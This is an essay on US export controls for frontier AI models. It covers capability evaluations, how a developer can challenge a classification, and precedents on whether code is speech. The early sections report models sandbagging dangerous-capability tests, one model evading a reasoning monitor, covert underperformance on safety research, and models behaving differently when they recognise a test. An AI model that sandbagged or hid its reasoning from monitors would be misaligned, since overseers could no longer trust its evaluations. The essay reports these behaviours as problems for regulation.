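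Later analysis found that one example would have raised this model's hacking score by about 35 percentage points. Training on one example restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest ones, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The study used too few models to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues warn that a skill researchers locked with a password may be easier to restore than one a model hides for its own reasons.

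Newer models can be better at hiding deliberate errors when told to. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent for both. The instruction alone would have moved either model below a legal threshold of 75 per cent. OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, and had a monitor read their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

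Programming tests used to seem less vulnerable to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes stated an intention to underperform but then wrote correct code. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sandbagging on OpenAI's software tasks, even when told to sandbag. GPT-6 Astra did sandbag on them, and when OpenAI told it to avoid detection, the monitor reading its reasoning caught none of it. A regulator therefore can't assume that a hacking test is immune to sandbagging just because it requires working code.

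### Underperformance nobody asked for

There is much less evidence that models sandbag without such instructions or incentives. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sandbag when prompted but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

The most serious later report concerns GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that the model quietly did worse when helping with AI safety research. AISI had looked for unprompted sabotage of such research before the model's release and found none. If the later reports are right, a model can underperform selectively in ways that pre-release tests miss. But the reports concern the quality of the model's help to researchers, and do not show that it lowered its score on a dangerous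 capability test.

To hide an ability only from testers, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. This evaluation awareness is increasingly common. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and found that the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 per cent of samples, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51 per cent. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour therefore provided little evidence about the model's true tendencies.

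Models' written reasoning reveals only some of their awareness of being tested, so Anthropic also examines their internal activity. Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to figures that cheema quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

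*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment by a pseudonymous outside researcher, who gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate fell only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent. The researcher calls the results very tentative.

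These studies measure how models tend to behave. Awareness of a test can change that behavior without changing what the models can do. It may also raise a model's score on a hacking evaluation, because the model may attack a target more readily if the target appears fake. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the case for trusting a low capability score, but it does not prove that the score is too low.

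*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose from near zero to almost the level of American models within months. A Chinese model that underperformed on the test would look less comparable to an American one than it was, which would make it harder for an American exporter to argue foreign availability. If the Chinese model's weights are public, testers could at least train it further before comparing the two.

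### Rivals, agencies and the choice not to test

Some people would gain from a high score. A competitor, for example, could get a rival's best model removed from foreign markets by reporting a dangerous result. Amazon's report has already led to a licence order, but Amazon was also a large investor in Anthropic. Nobody has shown that it acted for competitive gain, so this incentive is still a prediction.

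Competitors could mislead officials without lying by running many tests and reporting only the worst result. Suppose 20 companies each test a model that is below the threshold, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting it above. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one company will get a result above the threshold. Officials could guard against this by requiring anyone who reports a result to disclose every test they ran, and by repeating the test themselves.

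Agencies may also be biased towards finding danger, because such findings can bring them larger budgets and more authority. Officials would probably also face more blame for clearing a model that someone later used in an attack than for restricting a harmless one, because the lost sales and research are harder to see. The National Security Agency reportedly wanted export controls on Anthropic before it reviewed the Amazon report, but that does not show that the agency exaggerated its findings.

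The simplest way for a developer to avoid a bad result is not to test. Developers now publish alarming results quite freely. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, and no export rule required a licence as a result. If one did, a developer's lawyers might advise it to run only the legally required tests. This is another prediction, but existing law already gives firms a reason to avoid knowing what their models can do. CSET notes that firms are liable when they "have knowledge" of an export violation, and that a whole firm is legally presumed to know what any one employee knows. One engineer's unofficial experiment could therefore create a legal problem for the company. Less testing would also harm the public, since developers use the same tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

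BIS has dealt with a version of this problem in chipmaking. Factories that make chips for other companies cannot easily check whether a customer's design exceeds the export limits, so they rely mainly on the customer's word. In 2023 the agency told them to investigate further whenever a design had more than 50 billion transistors and included high-bandwidth memory, two features they can see. An AI rule could similarly use training computation to determine which developers had to run a test, even though it is a weak measure of how dangerous a model is. Those developers could then not avoid the restrictions by choosing not to test.

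### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

Independent testing removes the developer's control over prompts and budgets, but outsiders still depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80 per cent of long hacking runs, which makes sandbagging harder to spot. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) argues that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The problem is likely to grow, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening.

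Letting testers train the model further is the most promising countermeasure, because it restored the hidden performance in the AISI study. It requires at least one correct example of each kind of task, which for weapons work is itself dangerous material, and developers may be reluctant to give outsiders that much control over their weights. The training also tends to improve models whose performance was not hidden, which is a serious problem if the government wants to punish concealment. This matters less for an export licence, because a foreign buyer who receives the weights can train the model the same way. The rule could use the score after a stated amount of training, regardless of whether anyone had hidden anything.

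Penalties for false reports work best against outright lies, such as submitting one set of weights and exporting another, and are much weaker against a developer that reports a true score from a half-hearted test. The government could require developers to disclose their attempts, tools, budget and any higher scores they obtained, which would make selective reporting a false statement. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the company knew, and if the model itself had sandbagged and fooled its developer, no one might be guilty. Legal bans also don't always deter cheating. Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests for years, even though the law specifically banned it.

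Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers or training it to fail those particular questions. If the test runs on the developer's own servers, staff could record the questions, so the government would need a copy of the weights or a secure place to run them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test by its style. If a model reasons about how a test will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating the test much as if the model had seen its questions in training. By that standard, even a classified benchmark could give an unreliable score.

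## How an exporter can challenge a classification

A developer that thinks the government has wrongly restricted its model can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, and sometimes go to court. Suppose a list entry covers the unpublished weights of any model that solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks, and government testers report that a company's new model solved 53. The company might argue that the score is a fluke, since a model that would solve only 49 per cent of all such tasks scores 53 or higher about 24 per cent of the time. It might argue that the test was unfair because half the tasks came from one family, or that 50 per cent is too low a threshold for a dangerous model. Or it might argue that Commerce has no legal power to restrict the model, whatever its score. American export law treats these arguments very differently, and the company may have a good argument that no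 agency or court is obliged to consider.

### Asking Commerce to think again

The first formal step is usually a classification request, which asks BIS which list entry, if any, covers a product. The exporter sends a technical description, and section 750.2 of the regulations gives BIS 14 days to answer. For an AI model, that description would have to include an evaluation report and a fingerprint of the tested weights. BIS could take the report on trust or ask the government's testers at CAISI to repeat the test. CAISI might have time to rerun an existing test within the 14 days but not to design a better one.

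A company with a legal question can request an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to give within 30 days. This is the natural way to ask whether hosted access counts as an export, and BIS issued its three opinions on remote computing in response to such requests. But a favourable opinion offers limited protection. All three opinions were still on the agency's website when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted foreigners' remote use of Claude Fable 5.

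A developer can also apply for a licence and contest a refusal. Before refusing, BIS must tell the applicant that it intends to refuse, state the legal basis and explain its specific concerns as far as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. A developer that has seen only a score may first learn of officials' concerns from this notice.

After an adverse decision, the company can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, Part 756 of the regulations, allows an appeal by anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action. BIS's *Appeals* (2008) sets a deadline of 45 days from the date on the written notice. The appeal must include a full written statement of why the decision was wrong. The Under Secretary will not ordinarily accept further material more than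 30 days after the appeal is filed or after a submission the Under Secretary has requested.

That timetable would suit a developer that wanted to repeat a hacking test on several hundred new tasks, but the developer would need to know how the government ran the original test, and it might not. The company can request an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary may refuse one, according to the Export Administration Regulations' *Appeals* (2001). If there is a hearing, the company bases its presentation on what it has already submitted and what the department has chosen to release. The regulations call for a decision within a reasonable time but set no specific deadline. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

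The official who decides appeals is also hardly neutral. If Anthropic had appealed the June order, it would have been asking Jeffrey Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior. Kessler later defended the order before Congress.

An exporter cannot appeal every decision. *Introduction*, a 2019 version of Part 756 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), excludes issuing or amending a regulation from appeal. A company could therefore appeal a finding that its model crossed a published threshold, but not the threshold itself. It could ask BIS to change the threshold at any time, and BIS could decline. If the government instead designated models the way it puts foreign firms on the Entity List, a developer might not be able to appeal the designation either. An interagency committee decides listed firms' requests for removal, and its decision is final under the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile.

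Part 768 of the regulations has a separate procedure for foreign availability claims. It accepts evidence such as foreign manufacturers' catalogues, operating manuals, trade articles and eyewitness statements, and allows about four months for a decision. A catalogue can establish that a foreign machine tool cuts as precisely as an American one, but an AI developer would need broad test results on a foreign rival. Anthropic's June comparison with Kimi K2.7 would not have been enough, because a model can match Fable 5 on a few easy flaws without being comparable in general. If the rival's weights are free to download, the developer could easily show that foreign buyers can get enough copies. The procedure applies only to items controlled for national security reasons, so it would probably not help against a letter based on military-intelligence end uses.

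A developer making any of these claims would want evidence from a tester with no stake in the result, but an export order can make that evidence harder to get. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the June order cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the two models.

### What remains for the courts

In most areas of American regulation, a company that loses a challenge within an agency can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary, ignores the evidence or exceeds the agency's powers. But *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts most functions under the 2018 export statute from that Act's requirements for public notice and comment, its rules for formal hearings and its provisions on judicial review.

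The loss of ordinary judicial review severely limits a developer's ability to challenge an evaluation. A developer might be able to prove that testers examined the wrong checkpoint, ignored the margin of error or cleared a rival with the same score. Any of these errors could persuade a judge to send the decision back under the Administrative Procedure Act, but none gives the developer a claim by itself under the export statute.

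Section 4821 makes an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a formal hearing and which courts can review in the usual way. Perversely, a developer that obeys a mistaken classification has almost no access to a judge, while one that ignores it and is fined gets a hearing at which Commerce must prove that the export needed a licence. Few companies would ignore a classification to get a hearing, since a wilful violation is also a crime.

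A company can still bring two kinds of lawsuit. In the first, called an *ultra vires* claim, it argues that the agency has acted beyond its statutory power. According to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026), the company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated "a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory". Showing that the company's reading of the statute is better than the agency's is not enough.

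The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit applied this test in *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a yarn maker in Xinjiang on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that Congress had not authorised export controls to protect human rights. The court found no clear prohibition against restricting exports to foreign entities that violate human rights, noted that human rights can be a matter of foreign policy, and refused to suspend the listing.

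FedEx lost a similar case. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (2020), FedEx claimed that the export rules burdened its delivery business so heavily that they violated due process and exceeded the department's authority. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2022 that FedEx had no valid *ultra vires* claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court likened such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

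Dong, a lawyer at a group that litigates over technology safety, thinks a challenge could still succeed if it relies on the right statutory provision. She cites the rule that "no fee may be charged" for export licence applications, which she argues the Trump administration broke by demanding a share of Nvidia's revenue from China. A judge can apply that rule without reviewing anyone's technical judgement.

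An AI developer would need something equally definite. The statute's definition of an export helps, but it describes what Commerce may regulate without expressly forbidding it to regulate anything else. The emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited is easier to challenge, because it requires an identification process and excludes "informational materials". But the military-intelligence regulation he also cited has neither limit. A company that won on the emerging-technology power would still have to defeat the military-intelligence regulation, or persuade the court that remote use is so plainly not an export that neither could apply.

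Commerce might also argue that the company can already reach a court through the penalty hearing. That argument would be hard to sustain because the Supreme Court said in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) that it does not normally require people to break a rule and risk punishment in order to test it.

### The right to see and answer the evidence

The other lawsuit still available is a constitutional challenge. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar constitutional claims in court unless Congress made that intent very clear, and Dong concludes that the export statute does not meet this standard. A developer could claim that the government retaliated against it for its speech or denied it due process.

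*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the most useful due process precedent. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's action, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President ordered the sale.

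A developer with those rights could point out, for example, that testers had disabled the model's safeguards when the company was selling only hosted access, or that five supposedly different tasks contained the same flaw. But those rights cover only unclassified evidence. If the government classified the benchmark, the threshold and the score, the developer might receive only a letter confirming that its model had crossed the threshold.

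The developer would first have to show that the government had taken something the Constitution protects. Ralls owned its wind farms outright. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so Commerce would argue that a licence requirement does not take away anything the developer was entitled to. Anthropic had a stronger position in June than a company planning its first foreign sale would have, because the order interrupted service to existing customers and stopped Anthropic's own employees from using its models.

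A recent ruling in another dispute suggests how a court might treat such a case. In February and March 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from federal work after a quarrel over military uses of Claude. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had denied the company due process. Judge Rita Lin followed a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Unless there is a particular need for urgency, officials must notify an organisation before labelling it a national security risk, disclose the unclassified material they rely on and let it reply in writing.

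In the supply-chain case, a reply from Anthropic would have exposed a factual mistake. The government's four-page justification relied mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic lacked the access to deployed models needed to do this, and the government did not dispute that in court. Officials could make a similar error if they misunderstand how an evaluation worked, and a developer could quickly correct it if officials showed the developer their method before deciding.

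Commerce would have a better claim to urgency in an export case. Judge Lin accepted that the government may act first and explain later when delay would defeat its purpose, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money. A newly discovered jailbreak might justify a few days without a hearing, but 18 days without a written explanation is much harder to justify, since Anthropic's staff were already meeting officials and could have responded to one.

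The ruling also bears on pretext, meaning an official reason that conceals the real one. The government wrote its memorandum after taking two of the three actions the memorandum was supposed to justify, and officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government had changed its explanation once the first one failed, and that this was powerful evidence of pretext (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Judge Lin found that the actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism.

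Someone challenging the June export order could point to similar signs of pretext. Officials gave reporters several different reasons for the order, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the order could still have had a genuine basis, since a trusted partner had reported a real bypass. Pretext is also harder to use in an export case, because Judge Lin could set aside the supply-chain designation as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas an exporter would need to base a constitutional claim on the same evidence.

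It is unclear whether the government has appealed her ruling. The day after the ruling, Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case, over a designation under a different rule, was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court's view would matter more to exporters because many challenges to Commerce reach it.

### Secret criteria in criminal trials

A developer can also contest a classification as a defendant, and courts have tolerated much less secrecy in criminal cases. Doli Pulungan tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The munitions list covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". At his trial, an official testified that the State Department had determined this model qualified, but the department did not reveal which specifications it had used or how the scope met them.

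The Seventh Circuit overturned his conviction in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) because the prosecution had not proved that he knew the scopes needed a licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook also attacked the secret determination. He likened it to the methods of totalitarian governments, because an unnamed official could keep the designation "in a desk drawer" until a criminal trial and no judge could review it.

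*United States v. Wu* (2013) concerned two people who had shipped American electronics to China, including phase shifters, which are used in radar. The State Department decided after the shipments that these parts were on the munitions list, and the trial judge told the jury to accept that decision. The First Circuit threw out the two convictions that depended on that instruction, because the jury should have decided for itself whether the parts met the list's description. It upheld most of the other convictions and rejected the argument that the export rules were too vague to enforce.

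If a developer exported a model that nobody had designated, and prosecutors later produced a classified test on which the model scored 53, the reasoning of both courts would count heavily against the prosecutors. They would have to prove that the developer knew it was breaking the law, which is difficult when the developer could not have known the threshold. Under *Wu*, they would also have to persuade a jury that the model crossed the threshold, so jurors would need to hear something about the tasks, the attempts and the margin of error. Federal law lets a judge replace secret documents with summaries, but only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence.

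The government could avoid most complaints about unfair surprise by telling a developer in writing, before any export, that its model was now controlled. If an export rule made that notice the legal test, prosecutors would need to prove only that the company received it and exported anyway. Courts have accepted a similar arrangement in terrorism cases. In *United States v. Afshari* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that people accused of funding a designated terrorist organisation could not dispute the designation at their trial. However, advance notice would not give the developer any way to show that the model's evaluation score was wrong.

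The government has a serious reason to keep the test itself secret. Published hacking tasks would show foreign intelligence services which attacks American experts consider most dangerous and perhaps which defences they consider weak. Developers could also train their models on the tasks, and the government would then have to build a new test. Pulungan's riflescopes raised no such problem, because publishing a military specification doesn't change how a scope performs.

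The government could keep the tasks secret but disclose the test's settings and number of task families, which a developer would need to contest a score. A judge could examine the rest in private, and Part 756 already has a procedure for protecting national security information during a lawsuit. But a judge reading a hacking benchmark alone would probably miss its faults. The Ninth Circuit suggested better methods in *Al Haramain v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a case about an organisation's frozen assets. It held that officials should have considered giving the organisation an unclassified summary or showing the secret evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. For a benchmark, the person with the clearance would also need to know how to evaluate AI models.

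### The customer that sued

A customer, Legion LegalTech, brought the only lawsuit that has directly challenged the June order. Legion is a small firm in San Jose that makes software to help lawyers draft court documents. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) recounts how its founder discovered, partway through a day of development work, that Fable 5 was no longer available. He had four large projects under way. Legion's other developers are based in Canada, so the order's ban on foreign nationals covered them even though their employer was American.

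Legion sued in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export statute, the emergency powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and to suspend it during the case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

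Section 4821 would have been an immediate obstacle to Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. The most promising argument was that using a model over the internet does not release its technology, and a piece in the Harvard Law Review also supports this view. To win with that argument, Legion would still have had to show a plain violation of the statute.

Legion would also have had to establish standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Its injury was concrete, and a ruling against the order would have let Anthropic restore the service. The government could have disputed that the order caused the injury, since Anthropic had cut off more users than the order required. But courts accept causation when the harm follows predictably from the government's effect on someone else, and Anthropic had no other reliable way to comply. The link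 between the order and the harm was direct for the Canadian developers. Dong's survey of the case law also treats customers who lose supply as suitable plaintiffs.

No judge ruled on any of this. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned. Legion could have tried to continue, since courts sometimes let a case proceed when the government could easily repeat what it has stopped doing, and Commerce had reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. But it would have been paying lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of those lawyers as saying that the case "was never just about Legion" and reports her warning that other companies face the same threat.

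Anthropic, the obvious plaintiff, did not join the lawsuit. It told reporters that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It also needed the same officials' approval to get its models back. Any developer in that position has a reason to negotiate first. Commerce can therefore impose an order of doubtful legality and lift it after a few weeks without setting a precedent.

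### The suit for the review framework

Another case concerns the rules for reviewing new models before release. Alongside the classified benchmark, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework for how developers submit models and how "trusted partners" get early access. The White House finished the framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but saw no need to "broadcast" it.

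On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over abuses of executive power, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the text, the participants and the legal basis. It sued them on 1 September. Section 4821 does not bar such a suit, because the provisions it excludes do not include section 552 of title 5, which contains the Freedom of Information Act. The group also does not have to show that any order harmed it, since anyone may request government records.

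The group's suit expressly does not seek the classified benchmark or its threshold, so a developer would not learn what score its model needs even if the group won completely. The suit might reveal whether a developer may see its results, ask for a retest or object before the government shares a finding with Commerce. A developer could hardly prepare a challenge without knowing those things.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to search their files by 15 September and release what they could by the end of that month. When it was filed, only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request, saying that limited resources would delay its reply beyond 20 days. Rothrock, who supported the motion, had made his own requests about the export restrictions in June.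 The first agency to respond took 58 days, more than three times as long as the export order lasted, and refused to expedite his request.

Later in September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor. It is unclear whether the court has since ordered the agencies to produce it.

### Which objection could succeed

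The company whose model scored 53 should take its objection to BIS rather than to a court. BIS can order a larger test and change its decision without admitting that it broke the law. A court would at most make BIS disclose the unclassified evidence and consider the company's reply, and BIS could then confirm the same result.

Whether the company can object to the test depends on how BIS writes the rule. If the entry describes an ability in general terms and lets officials decide how to measure it, the company can argue on appeal that the officials' test measured it badly. If the entry names a particular test, the rule is more predictable but harder to correct, because objecting to the test means challenging the regulation itself, which Part 756 excludes from appeal.

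A developer has no realistic forum for objecting to the threshold once the rule is final. The export statute does not generally require BIS to take comments on its rules, although the emerging-technology process does. The developer would have to object in comments under that process, in a petition to BIS, or in Congress.

Only the objection to legal authority belongs mainly in court. AI developers also have their best arguments there, at least for hosted access, because the objection depends on statutory wording that judges can interpret for themselves. But a ruling may come too late to help. Judge Lin suspended the supply-chain measures within about a month but took six months to reach a final decision, and a developer may have replaced the disputed model by then.

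A designation by the NSA's director under Executive Order 14409 might be easier to challenge than a classification by BIS. Section 4821 shields functions exercised under the export statute from ordinary court review, but the director acts under a presidential order. At present a developer could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a designation, because courts review only final actions with legal consequences and a designation has almost none. If BIS required by rule a licence for every covered frontier model, the designation would have consequences, and a developer could argue that the NSA's decision was open to ordinary review even though the BIS rule was not. The government would reply that Congress has given judges no standard for assessing the NSA's choice, and that the evidence is secret. The government might well win, but the developer would have a chance to dispute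 the test and the score before a judge, which it would not have in a direct challenge to BIS.

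## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

A developer with no ordinary way to challenge a classification in court can still argue that the licence requirement violates the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts have not yet settled whether model weights are speech. The closest rulings concern computer code, and the earliest come from disputes in the 1990s over licences to export encryption software.

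### The book and the disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether its export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that explains encryption and prints human-readable source code for several encryption algorithms. The department said they did not. A week later he asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classed the disk as a munition.

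Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification, but not from hearing constitutional claims. He then assumed, without deciding, that the code and the programmer's comments on it were speech, and asked why the government was restricting them.

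The reason determined how closely he would examine the rule. If a government restricts speech because of the ideas or information in it, the restriction is content-based and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral restriction has some other purpose and only has to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. This easier test, intermediate scrutiny, comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest.

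The government said it wanted to keep foreign targets from hiding their communications from American intelligence. Richey found that this aim had nothing to do with any idea in the code, applied the easier test and upheld the control. Karn had objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to weigh it. A developer that raised foreign availability in a speech case might get the same answer, even if it had strong evidence from testing a Chinese rival's model.

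Richey left open whether source code without comments is speech, though he described it as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". He also did not decide whether the government could have controlled the book. The appeals court resolved neither point. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list while Karn's appeal was pending, and the court sent the case back in 1997.

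### Bernstein and licences to publish

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and officials said he did. He sued, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, meaning government action that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

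Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even when the government cites national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, however, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information, and no appeals court ruled on the order.

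A government that requires a licence before publication must provide safeguards, which the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to rule promptly. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove the case. Under other rulings, the law must also give officials definite criteria, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

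Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code is speech, and later that year that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she also struck down the Commerce Department's replacement rules, partly because they treated encryption more harshly than other software.

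The government appealed and lost 2–1 in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas exactly and to check one another's work. The rules made them get a licence before exporting code and gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse it. The rules also lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, because some decisions had no firm deadline and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

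Some export licensing and appeal decisions still have no fixed deadline, and section 4821 excludes ordinary judicial review. If weights are speech, a control list entry based on an evaluation would have much the same defects the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules.

The majority limited its ruling to source code as cryptographers use it and expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code. It did not decide whether the rules were content-based, because the missing safeguards were enough reason to strike down the rules.

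Less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor. Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, which made the rehearing moot. Bernstein returned to the trial court to challenge the remaining rules, but the case ended in 2003 without another ruling on whether his code was speech.

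### Junger and the missing national rule

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a licence to post most of the programs online. The trial court ruled against him, finding encryption source code too functional to count as protected expression.

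In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment applies to source code even though the code also runs a computer, and that this function matters when a judge decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the code. The court chose intermediate scrutiny, so the government would have had to show that the harm it feared was real and that the rules would reduce it.

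In Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech but did not decide whether the government could require a licence to export it. Commerce had changed the rules by then, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole.

None of these decisions set a rule for the whole country. A trial court's opinion does not bind other judges, so *Karn* and Patel's rulings matter only if later courts find them convincing. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion, so it does not bind even the courts of California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Only the Supreme Court could have settled the matter nationally, and after January 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions the exporters had challenged.

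### DVDs and printable guns

The next important case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned copyright law. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer uses them to inform another. But it upheld an order against posting the program, reasoning that the law targeted the program's ability to decrypt a DVD, which was not speech. A company could likewise persuade a judge that its weights are speech and still need a licence to export them.

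The question of whether code is speech came up again in export control in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take its gun files off the internet because posting them counted as exporting them, and the company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit left the restriction in place during the case because publication could not be undone if the government later won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* records that the Supreme Court refused to hear the dispute. The government settled in 2018, but several states sued to stop the settlement from taking effect.

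New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed challenged this law too, and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). The court held that code can be speech, but that "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts an expressive use of the code.

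The Third Circuit told judges to look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. It rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music, because a score cannot carry out a task merely by being written. It preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they contain plenty of information.

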